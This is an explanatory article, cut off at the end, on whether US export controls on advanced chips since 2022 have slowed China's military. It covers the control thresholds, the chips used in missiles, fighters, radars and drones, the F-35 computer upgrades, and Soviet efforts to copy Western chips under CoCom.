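# Did US Chip Export Controls Slow China's Military, or Are Older Chips Enough?

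## What do the controls restrict, and what were they meant to do to China's military?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules and has changed them repeatedly since. Officials mainly wanted to keep advanced computing away from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, though they also cited surveillance and human rights. Critics answer that missiles, radars and aircraft run mostly on specialised or old chips, which China can already make or buy, so banning the newest chips does little to limit these weapons. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "older chips" to mean two quite different things.

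### Process nodes, foundries and the two kinds of older chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many tiny switches called transistors. The industry sorts its manufacturing methods into generations, or process nodes, and labels each with a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits that do more work with the same electricity. The number used to match the size of a real feature on the chip, but today "7 nm" is more like a model name than a measurement.

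Mature-node chips, which are common in cars and washing machines, are made with a process of 28 nm or larger. Advanced-node chips are logic chips (ones that calculate rather than store) made with a process of roughly 16 or 14 nm or smaller. The 2022 controls target advanced-node chips and leave mature-node chips largely unrestricted. Memory chips are classified by different measures. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that feeds data to a processor very quickly.

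Many companies that design chips own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC in Shanghai is China's largest. This division of labour gives Washington much of its leverage, because a Chinese company that can design a good processor may still need a foreign factory, or a Chinese factory with foreign machines, to produce it.

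An AI accelerator is a data-centre processor designed for the very large numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators. Developers use them to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models (inference). "Compute" means the amount of calculation available.

An "older chip" may be a mature-node chip, such as a simple controller made on a 90 nm production line, which can steer a fin or manage a battery. Or it may be an older-generation accelerator that its maker has since replaced with something faster. Nvidia, for example, released the A100 in 2020 and has brought out several generations since. But TSMC makes the A100 on a 7 nm process, well inside the advanced range, and exporters need a US licence to send one to China. Evidence that a missile flies well on 90 nm parts doesn't show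 whether A100s are enough for a PLA data centre.

### From two generations behind to as large a lead as possible

Before 2022, Washington had a looser aim. *Export Controls* (2002), a study by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, described how officials had tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best commercial chipmaking. The practice applied to manufacturing equipment and materials, and no regulation mentioned it. In response to GAO's draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all said that this was not the goal of US policy. That denial is hard to accept, because the under secretary in charge of export administration had described the practice in March 2001 and confirmed it to GAO in January 2002, after leaving office. Commerce also conceded in its comment letter that it held "certain exports" of equipment to two generations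 behind.

The controls did not keep China two generations behind the United States, the gap set by the rule of thumb. In 1986 Chinese factories made chips with 5-micron (5,000 nm) features, and American factories made them with 1-micron features. By 2002, according to GAO, the figures were 0.18 and 0.13 microns, a gap of one generation or less. The gap narrowed for several reasons. The United States approved most licence applications for chipmaking equipment. The licences set conditions on use, but Commerce had made no checks in China on whether buyers met them. The government had also not completed a study since 1987 of what China could buy from other countries.

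China could buy a good deal from other countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 33-country forum meant to coordinate such controls, gave no member a veto over another's sales, and GAO found that the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In 1998 the US government refused to let the American company Emcore sell a Chinese institute a machine for making the compound semiconductors used in missiles and satellites, but the German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent machine.

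John Tkacik (2006) of the Heritage Foundation told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that SMIC had reportedly bought five Dutch lithography machines (the tools that print circuit patterns on silicon) in 2002. Washington was still refusing licences for machines of that type. Motorola obtained a US licence to make 0.25-micron chips at its own plant in Tianjin, and in 2003 traded the plant to SMIC for a tenth of SMIC's shares. Tkacik wanted the government to write the two-generations rule into law and enforce it rigidly. In *Export Controls* (2008), GAO still doubted that Commerce could ensure that Chinese buyers used semiconductor equipment as intended.

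On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology summit in Washington that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He added that the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their performance on the battlefield.

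In 2022 the best foundries were selling 5 nm chips in volume. The old rule of thumb would have let China buy equipment for chips two generations behind, at roughly 10 nm. The rule that BIS issued three weeks after the speech instead set the limit at 16/14 nm. Because that limit is fixed, each new node abroad widens the permitted gap unless Chinese companies close it by themselves.

### What the October 2022 rule restricts

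The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. Berkeley Lab's summary, *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, called the package unprecedented and divided it into new product categories that require licences, rules on foreign-made goods, controls on end uses and end users, and limits on what Americans may do.

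The product categories cover high-performance chips and the computers that contain them. Sending these to China requires a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year.

Goods made abroad needed a separate rule. An ordinary export control would miss a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, because the chip never passes through the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the chip still falls under US jurisdiction if it is the product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Nearly every advanced factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

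For manufacturing, the test is what a Chinese factory produces. An exporter needs a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows will help to develop or make chips at a facility in China that fabricates any of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with the non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors typical of those nodes;
- DRAM at 18 nm half-pitch or below, the half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array;
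- NAND flash with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

American citizens, residents and companies also need a licence to support such production, even when the goods are foreign and even when they cannot tell what the chips will be used for.

A factory that makes only 28 nm logic falls outside these limits. But besides restricting advanced chips for everyone in China, the United States uses the Entity List to restrict chips of all kinds, including mature-node ones, for named military customers. This is the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on it, among them the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, a research institute of the state missile and space company CASC, and the processor designer Phytium. For these 28, the licence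 requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, and the 2022 rule extended that scope to more foreign-made goods. The restriction on named customers works only as far as sellers know who is really buying, and mature-node parts sold by the million through distributors are hard to trace.

### The military reasons that BIS gave

Most of the reasons in the rule's preamble concern computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also wrote that China was using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. Its most concrete example is the National University of Defense Technology,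 which had built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors. US officials believed that these machines supported work on nuclear explosives.

A smaller part of the argument is about chips inside weapons. BIS stated that China was developing and producing advanced chips for use in weapons systems, and that the most advanced ones were necessary for missile and nuclear programmes. It pointed to the newest transistor design, called gate-all-around, which runs up to 50 percent faster than conventional ones and is inherently resistant to radiation, making it attractive for military satellites. In this passage, BIS describes what such chips could do but does not name a Chinese missile or aircraft that depends on one.

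The critics' point about old chips in weapons therefore counts only against this smaller part of the official case. It does not address the claim about supercomputers and AI, which concerns chips used in data centres to help develop weapons.

BIS also had to justify applying a rule with a military purpose to every buyer in China. It cited military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the defence sector. Earlier controls generally applied only when an American knew that a sale would serve a forbidden use. BIS argued that nobody can know this reliably when a commercial company and a weapons laboratory can draw on the same supplier, so it restricted the whole country's access, including the PLA's. Much of the intended military effect is therefore indirect, because it depends on China as a whole running short and on the PLA not getting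 priority for the available supply.

### How the rules measure a chip's power

To draw a line between permitted and restricted accelerators, regulators need a single number. The one they settled on is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each value. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing by the choice of format. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. An H100 in its fastest version performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, for calculations that skip zeros in the data. The regulatory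 formula ignores these.)

The 2022 rule used the TPP calculation but not yet the name. It restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, then the standard accelerator for AI work, scored just above the first threshold and exactly met the second.

TPP measures only a chip's peak computing speed, not how quickly memory can supply the chip with data. Memory speed matters more for some tasks, so later rules added separate limits on it.

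### What changed after 2022

- October 2023: BIS published two further rules on 25 October, one on computing chips and supercomputers and the other on manufacturing equipment, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) records. They dropped the condition about data exchange, which Nvidia had met by selling China versions of its chips with slower links. They also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China wherever in the world they operate, a provision that was still in force, according to Mondaq, after later rules lapsed. In a companion rule BIS put 13 more Chinese chip-design entities on the Entity List, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explained that foundries would need a licence to ship to them.
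- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment, enlarged the Entity List and brought HBM under control.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing with quotas for most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
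- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.
- November 2026: a rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, restricted the renting of compute to Chinese companies from data centres abroad.

The January 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's aim. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. The official justification also changed to say that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to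 the Federal Register text, BIS capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers, kept military users off limits, and required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent remote access by forbidden parties. The policy allowed companies to apply for licenses, but it does not show how many chips China received.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent accelerators that they could not import. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Export controls therefore did not stop data centres in third countries from serving customers who could not import the chips, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

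The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The same applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such customers. Companies that run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users, are exempt for that work. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though not when the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. (In keeping with a recent executive order,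 the text has "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".)

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, counted at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The figures for single chips turn this into something one can picture:

| Accelerator | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
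| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |

An independent figure supports the H100 value. The AI Diffusion Rule had set a national quota of 790,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each. Accelerators of this kind usually come eight to a server, so the threshold amounts to about 95 servers of H100s. That is small next to the clusters on which leading companies train their models, but useful for many other purposes. Because the rule adds up TPP, a large enough number of A100s counts as much as a smaller number of newer chips.

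The stated reasons are again military, but they also include intelligence work. BIS fears that rented compute could train or run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Almost everything known about China's compute therefore dates from a time when renting abroad was allowed, or at least when the industry believed it was. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements.

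### Three claims about whether the controls worked

People who say the controls succeeded or failed may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say the controls slowed China's military may mean that they held back its military chips. That claim depends on what happened to particular products and the organisations behind them, such as whether Phytium lost its foundry, whether a new radar processor came late, or whether a weapons laboratory had to use something worse. Mature-node parts, the Entity List and ordinary smuggling are all relevant, but general figures on Nvidia's sales to China provide little evidence.

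People who say the controls worked may mean that they slowed China's progress in advanced chips. Testing that claim requires industrial evidence, such as which nodes SMIC has reached, what share of its chips work, and how many accelerators Chinese companies have made, bought or rented. It also requires a guess at what would have happened without the controls. GAO reported in 2002, two decades before the 2022 controls, that self-sufficiency in semiconductors was the Chinese government's stated goal, so not every later delay or advance can be attributed to the controls.

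They may also mean that the controls preserved an American military advantage. That depends on both countries' armed forces, and chips are only one factor. China could fall well behind in accelerators without much harm to the PLA, if the PLA needs few of them or gets priority access. The United States could also have a large lead in chips but be slow to use them in weapons.

Chip technology and military strength can be only loosely connected. When GAO did its study, the US Air Force was testing the F-22, which became one of the best fighters in the world. Its electronics relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make in 2002. But the defence experts GAO consulted said that China's arms industry had trouble getting complex systems to work together, and that having the components did not guarantee a working weapon.

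## Which chips do weapons use, and why are they usually old?

Like the F-22, other important American weapons in use today have old chips, some of them older than those in the 1980s 8-bit Nintendo console, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. China keeps the parts lists of its weapons secret, so most public knowledge of military chips comes from American programmes. Those programmes show which chips are good enough for an effective weapon, but they are only indirect evidence of what the PLA uses.

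### What the chips do

A guided missile needs electronics to track its own motion, find its target and move its fins. Sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a control processor turns the measurements into fin commands hundreds of times a second, which takes little computing power. An autopilot that updates 500 times a second and needs 20,000 calculations per update performs 10 million calculations a second, a speed that desktop computers passed around 1990.

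The seeker in the missile's nose has the harder job of separating the target from noise and clutter in a stream of radar echoes or infrared images. It does this with signal processors, which are chips built for fast repetitive arithmetic. Designers often use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) for this. Engineers can reset an FPGA's internal connections after manufacture, so they can change how the seeker handles a new kind of jamming without replacing the chip. Power chips switch large currents to drive the fin motors and supply each component with the right voltage.

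A fighter contains the same types in larger numbers. The F-35's main computer, the integrated core processor, combines data from the radar, infrared cameras and electronic-warfare receivers into one picture for the pilot. Its original design had 22 plug-in modules, some for general computing, some for signals and some for images, according to Adams (2003) in *JSF*. The image modules used commercial FPGAs, and the main processors were Motorola's G4 PowerPC, which Apple also used in desktop computers. Three separate computers control the flight surfaces, constantly comparing results so that two can override a faulty third. Each contains two PowerPC chips, according to Lockheed Martin (2003), the aircraft's manufacturer.

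The antenna of a modern fighter or air-defence radar consists of hundreds or thousands of small modules, each with its own radio-frequency chips. One chip amplifies the outgoing pulse and another amplifies the faint echo. Makers build these chips from gallium arsenide or gallium nitride because silicon handles high power poorly at radar frequencies. Converters then digitize the echoes, and FPGAs and signal processors search the data for targets.

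Satellites need power chips for their solar panels and batteries, and radio-frequency chips for their links to the ground. Satellites that observe the Earth also need optical or infrared sensors. A satellite's control processor is usually a radiation-resistant model. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, uses a RAD750, which BAE Systems introduced twenty years earlier.

A small drone is simpler than any of these. Its flight controller reads motion sensors and sets the speed of four motors. A microcontroller (a processor with built-in memory) that costs a few dollars can do that. The drone also has a camera, a radio, a satellite-navigation receiver and power chips for the motors.

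| Chip | Typical use | Approximate feature size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel processor | F-22 fighter | 800 nm |
| RAD750 | Satellites and space probes | 250 or 150 nm |
| Gallium nitride amplifier | Radar antennas | 150 to 250 nm |
| Motorola G4 PowerPC | F-35, original design | 180 or 130 nm |
| STM32F4 microcontroller | Small drones | 90 nm |
| Kintex-7 FPGA | Signal processing | 28 nm |

All of these fall outside the 16/14 nm limit in the US manufacturing rule. The US National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that the Pentagon still needs chips made at decades-old nodes to keep its existing systems running. Investigators who took apart Russian weapons in Ukraine found many ordinary commercial parts.

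Chinese factories can make many of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* estimated that most products in the American defence supply chain probably contain at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry, though the number per product was small. Across all the industries surveyed, such chips made up about 2.8 percent of the total. Most defence suppliers did not know where their chips came from.

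### Why radars and heat-seekers depend on materials

A radar amplifier has to produce strong pulses without overheating. Gallium nitride withstands higher voltages than gallium arsenide, so a chip of the same size can deliver several times the power. The gain in range is smaller, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back. With everything else equal,

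detection range ∝ (transmitted power)^(1/4)

Five times the power therefore gives about 1.5 times the range. Antenna size matters more, because a larger antenna both concentrates the pulse and collects more of the echo. Doubling the antenna's area raises the range by about 40 percent, compared with 19 percent for doubling the power. Shrinking the amplifier's transistors increases neither the power nor the antenna size, and very small transistors fail at lower voltages.

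Infrared sensors are limited by the wavelengths they detect, roughly 3 to 12 micrometres, because pixels much smaller than the wavelength capture little extra detail. A pixel is typically 10 micrometres across or more, over a hundred times the feature size of a 90 nm chip. The distance at which a sensor can detect a jet engine depends on its optics, cooling and the quality of its crystal, which is often mercury cadmium telluride or indium antimonide.

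The National Academies committee wrote that new materials of this kind usually take a decade to get from invention to finished manufacturing. It credited such materials with much of the American advantage in detecting an enemy first. In 1998, Washington refused to let Emcore sell a machine that made materials of this kind. A limit on logic chips at 16/14 nm does not cover them.

The committee added that as military systems have become more digital, special materials give an advantage in a smaller part of each system. This weakens the case for ignoring node size. Two radars with identical antennas can perform quite differently if only one has enough computing power to detect a stealthy target through heavy jamming.

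### Why designers keep to old chips

Heat, vibration and radiation are the best-known reasons weapons use older chips. Military specifications commonly require a chip to work from −55 to 125 °C, compared with 0 to 70 °C for an ordinary commercial chip. Vibration mostly threatens the packaging and solder joints, where older designs have a long track record. The effect of radiation, however, depends directly on feature size. A charged particle can flip a stored bit, and a smaller transistor holds less charge, so a weaker particle can flip it.

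These problems make new chips more expensive to use in harsh environments but seldom rule them out. Engineers can store data with error-correcting codes, run the same calculation on several circuits, or test commercial chips and keep the ones that survive. AMD sells a version of a 7 nm chip for use in space. The F-35's newest cockpit display uses a commercial AMD graphics processor that passed temperature screening, according to *The Modernization Platform Behind F-35 Lightning II TR-3*, a page from Lynx, one of the software suppliers.

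Qualifying a chip for a weapon takes longer. Engineers have to heat, cool, shake and sometimes irradiate samples, then test the chip again inside the finished system with its software. If they change the processor later, they have to repeat much of the work. Designers therefore have good reason to choose a chip that has worked without trouble for several years and to keep using it.

A weapon can enter service long after that decision. In November 2003 Lockheed Martin expected to deliver the final configuration of the F-35's core processor in 2004, but the US Marine Corps did not declare its first F-35 squadron ready for combat until July 2015. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *F-35 jet fighters to take integrated avionics to a whole new level* (2003), Lockheed Martin manager Dave Jeffreys explained that the team had planned for technicians to replace a 1 GHz processor board with a 2 GHz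 one without a redesign. The companies expected the aircraft to serve for more than thirty years.

Cost is another reason weapons usually use old chips. In a budget document for fiscal 2015, the Department of Defense put the defence share of the world chip market at less than 0.1 percent. Slides it presented in 2022 put weapons systems at about 1 percent of American demand. Developing a new chip at an advanced node can cost up to a billion dollars, and the National Academies committee noted that even raising an order from 10,000 units to 100,000 does not justify that. A complex design can occupy 300 to 400 engineers, according to the same study. FPGAs are popular partly because thousands of customers share their development cost. Jeffreys said in 2003 that his team was trying to stop using custom chips because they were so troublesome to support over an aircraft's life.

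Supporting a weapon means finding spare parts for decades. Commercial foundries close or convert old production lines when demand falls, but an air force may need the same controller thirty years after the first delivery. China has some advantage here because its companies are adding mature-node capacity faster than anyone else.

American military chips are old partly because of security rules, not engineering needs. The Pentagon sends sensitive custom designs to approved manufacturers under its Trusted Foundry programme. Around 2018 the most advanced process available there was 90 nm, so any AI chips the Pentagon made under its own rules would have had to use it. The National Academies committee regarded this as a failure and urged the Pentagon to adopt new commercial chips as soon as they appear. An old chip in an American weapon therefore doesn't prove that its designers had no use for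 a better one.

### A weapon frozen in 2016

Suppose a Chinese missile enters service in 2026 with electronics that its designers finalized in 2016. They wanted processors that had been in use for about five years, so they chose from those on sale in 2011. The most advanced foundries were only starting 28 nm production then, and proven parts came from 40, 65 or 90 nm lines.

SMIC could make all of those in 2016. It already sold 40 and 65 nm chips in volume and had started 28 nm production in 2015. China's defence factories lagged far behind, with 250 to 500 nm lines as recently as 2009, but a missile autopilot would have run on chips from those lines too. When BIS issued its rule in October 2022, the missile's design was six years old, and none of its processors needed a process that the rule restricted. An imported FPGA or sensor could still have been a problem, because the Entity List also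 covers old parts if the buyer is listed.

The same exercise is less favorable to China for a weapon whose design was frozen in 2022 and which is due in 2032. Chips that were five years old in 2022 included some made at 16 and 10 nm. SMIC had sold 14 nm chips since 2019 and by August 2023 had made a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone, as Manoj Harjani described in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. But it made them with foreign equipment that the United States was trying to cut off, and many of the chips on each wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory prints them) were defective.

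Defects matter much less for weapons than for phones or data centres, because weapons need so few chips. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres. If only 30 percent work, the wafer still yields about 190, so 10,000 missiles with one such chip each would need 53 wafers. A large factory processes that many in less than a day. Small orders make the Pentagon an unattractive customer, but they would also let the PLA tolerate a wasteful production line, provided that SMIC or another Chinese foundry accepted them.

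Cheap drones are an exception to the ten-year pattern. Their makers can change the electronics in months, so a shortage of new chips would affect drones much sooner than it would affect fighters or missiles.

### What Song and Wong argued in October 2022

Within weeks of the first rule, two military commentators, Song Zhongping and Antony Wong Tong, told the South China Morning Post that the controls would have little immediate effect on China's arms production. Song said military equipment takes so long to develop that it tends to use very stable chips from earlier generations. He added that decades of Western arms embargoes had already forced China to make its own processors for weapons and space missions. Wong, who is based in Macau, said civilian chips were more advanced than military ones.

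The newspaper supported the point with the F-35, writing that its core processor was about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, which Intel made on a 90 nm process. The general idea is right, but the comparison understates the processor's speed. Adams gave the planned speeds as 40.8 billion operations a second for general data, 75.6 billion for signals and 225.6 billion multiply-and-add steps for images. A fast Pentium 4 from 2004 had a theoretical peak of about 14 billion calculations a second of the kind used on signals. The F-35's planned speed for signals alone was more than five times that, because it used many chips together.

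The newspaper understated the feature size of the aircraft's chips. Motorola made the G4 processors of 2003 at 180 or 130 nm, which is coarser than the Intel chip's 90 nm. SMIC was then making 180 nm chips and had begun work at 130 nm, although it could not have designed a G4. These figures describe the F-35's original design, and F-35s in service have since received newer computers, called Technology Refresh 2.

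The article also stated that SMIC could mass-produce only chips of 28 nm and above. That was already out of date in October 2022, because SMIC was producing 14 nm chips, and it is badly out of date now. SMIC's greater capability strengthens Song's argument about weapons, since it leaves fewer military parts out of China's reach.

A Chinese doctoral student who was about to manage military technology development gave a similar account. He called the ban "ineffective in terms of military use", because missiles, space systems and jets needed chips of 28 nm and above. Christina Knight quoted him in an Asia Times article based on conversations with more than 60 engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is one anonymous source, but his view fits the evidence on nodes. He also expected the use of AI for drones and their coordination to be 15 to 20 years away, which now looks far too slow.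 By 2024 Ukrainian units were flying small drones that could follow a target on their own in the last part of an attack.

In the same newspaper interview, Wong conceded that he expected armed forces to use more and more advanced civilian technology, and he wanted China to speed up its efforts to do so. People who cite the article tend to leave this out. Harjani also thought that the controls restricted only a small part of what the PLA could field at the time, but that they would matter more as it came to rely on AI. Song and Wong's 2022 claims hold up well for weapons already in production but are much weaker as a forecast.

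### The F-35's newer computer

The F-35 itself is evidence against the idea that old processors are enough. Its latest upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), replaces the core processor, the memory system and the cockpit display. L3Harris (2026), which makes the equipment, puts the gain in computing power at 25 times, while L3Harris' *TR-3* (2023) gives 37 times for the core processor alone. Even the lower figure is a large increase for an aircraft whose designers believed in 2003 that they had "all the processing and bandwidth we need", as Jeffreys put it. The extra computing power is for new sensors and electronic-warfare equipment, and for tracking more threats at once.

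The F-35's TR-3 upgrade uses commercial Intel processors, according to Lynx. Lockheed Martin (2018) announced the supplier of the new core processor in September of that year, when Intel's newest chips in volume production were made on a 14 nm process. If the designers used one of those chips, the best-known example of a weapon that needs newer processors is at the limit set by US export controls. China's SMIC could print features of that size a year later.

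The upgrade also shows how long it takes for a fast chip to improve a weapon. TR-3 first flew in January 2023. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 aircraft with it, but none was ready for combat, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. To make the new computers stable enough for delivery, the programme had to switch off some combat functions that already worked on older aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, GAO put the cost of the suite at $1.9 billion and reported in 2025 that officials expected the first combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late, because of hardware and software problems.

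In June 2026 a US Navy depot delivered the first F-35Bs it had converted from the older computers (Satam 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). The new jets still could not fly in combat that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

The older computers had trouble as well. DOT&E found that the latest software for Technology Refresh 2 needed at least thirteen versions instead of the planned three. Testers reported 17 faults in it during fiscal 2025, many in functions that had worked before. A country with 14 nm processors and poor software would have a worse aircraft than one with 130 nm processors and good software. TR-3 shows that air forces want newer chips, but it also shows that denying a rival those chips may make no difference to its aircraft for years.

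### AI aboard drones and satellites

Recognising a target in a video image takes far more calculation than steering a missile. A small object-recognition model needs roughly 9 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, it needs about 260 billion operations a second, which is about 26,000 times the load of the missile autopilot above and more than an old microcontroller can handle.

A mature-node chip can run an AI model if the model is small. Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a 2019 computer module about the size of a memory stick, performs up to 472 billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 5 to 10 watts. TSMC made its processor at 20 nm, which the American limit does not cover. The larger Jetson AGX Orin, with an 8 nm chip, performs about 138 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and uses up to 60 watts. The Orin performs around fifty times as many operations per watt,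 although part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers.

Power is the main constraint on a small aircraft. A quadcopter that needs 200 watts to hover loses about 5 percent of its flight time to a 10-watt computer and 23 percent to a 60-watt one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, more than the motors do. The National Academies committee therefore called lower energy use critical for putting more intelligence into munitions, drones and autonomous systems. A drone with an older chip can still home in on a vehicle its operator has picked out, but a newer chip lets a drone of the same weight run a larger model, search a wider area or navigate by the terrain when an enemy jams its satellite signals.

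Satellites have even tighter limits on power and heat, because they run on solar panels and can shed heat only by radiating it into space. Still, the European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used a 28 nm Intel chip to run a small AI model that discarded cloudy pictures before transmission. Finding ships in open water is a comparable job. Tracking many moving objects across several kinds of sensor takes much more computing, so an operator who wants to do that in orbit has good reason to pay for a radiation-tolerant 7 nm chip.

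The American limits on accelerators also do not cover the chips that a drone would carry. Nvidia's AGX Orin scores about 1,100 on the TPP formula (138 × 8), far below the 2022 rule's threshold of 4,800. A Chinese military customer on the Entity List would need a licence to buy one, but an ordinary Chinese robotics company would not. If Nvidia stopped selling them, SMIC's 7 nm process would be fine enough to make a Chinese equivalent.

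## What do the Soviet and Russian cases show?

The Soviet Union and present-day Russia both armed themselves while the United States and its allies withheld electronics from them. The Soviet Union copied Western chips in its own factories and stayed years behind. Russia has only a small chip industry, so it buys ordinary Western parts through middlemen. Their weapons are some evidence of what China's military could do without the newest chips.

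### CoCom and the copied chips

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. Its lists covered nuclear reactors, guided missiles, computers and microelectronics, according to The Insider. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described CoCom in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) as an informal body whose members could approve exceptions, including for computers. Any one member could block an exception, a power that no member of the later Wassenaar Arrangement has. CoCom closed in 1994.

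The Soviet Union built a large organisation to get round the embargo. Its Military-Industrial Commission collected requests from weapons designers and had about half a billion roubles a year to spend on Western hardware and documents. A KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West many of the details in 1981. In September 1985 Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, circulated a US government white paper on the Soviet effort, which the CIA later declassified as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985).

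According to the white paper, most Soviet chips were based on Western ones. The KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers worked the American part number into their own. Copies of two Texas Instruments chip families had been in Soviet strategic and tactical weapons since the mid-1970s. Soviet buyers had also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment over about a decade.

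Copying American chips guaranteed a delay, because adapting a chip and reaching pilot production took at least three years, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). Soviet factories also wasted much of their output. With American equipment and methods, they would have produced more than ten times as many chips in the same floor space.

Denser chips were harder to copy, because someone who dissects a finished chip can see its circuits but not the processing steps behind them. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 panel judged copying such chips generally unproductive. The panel worried more about machines such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because even a few could let Soviet factories produce other hardware in quantity. Today's limits on chipmaking equipment rest on much the same reasoning.

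### How far behind the Soviet Union was

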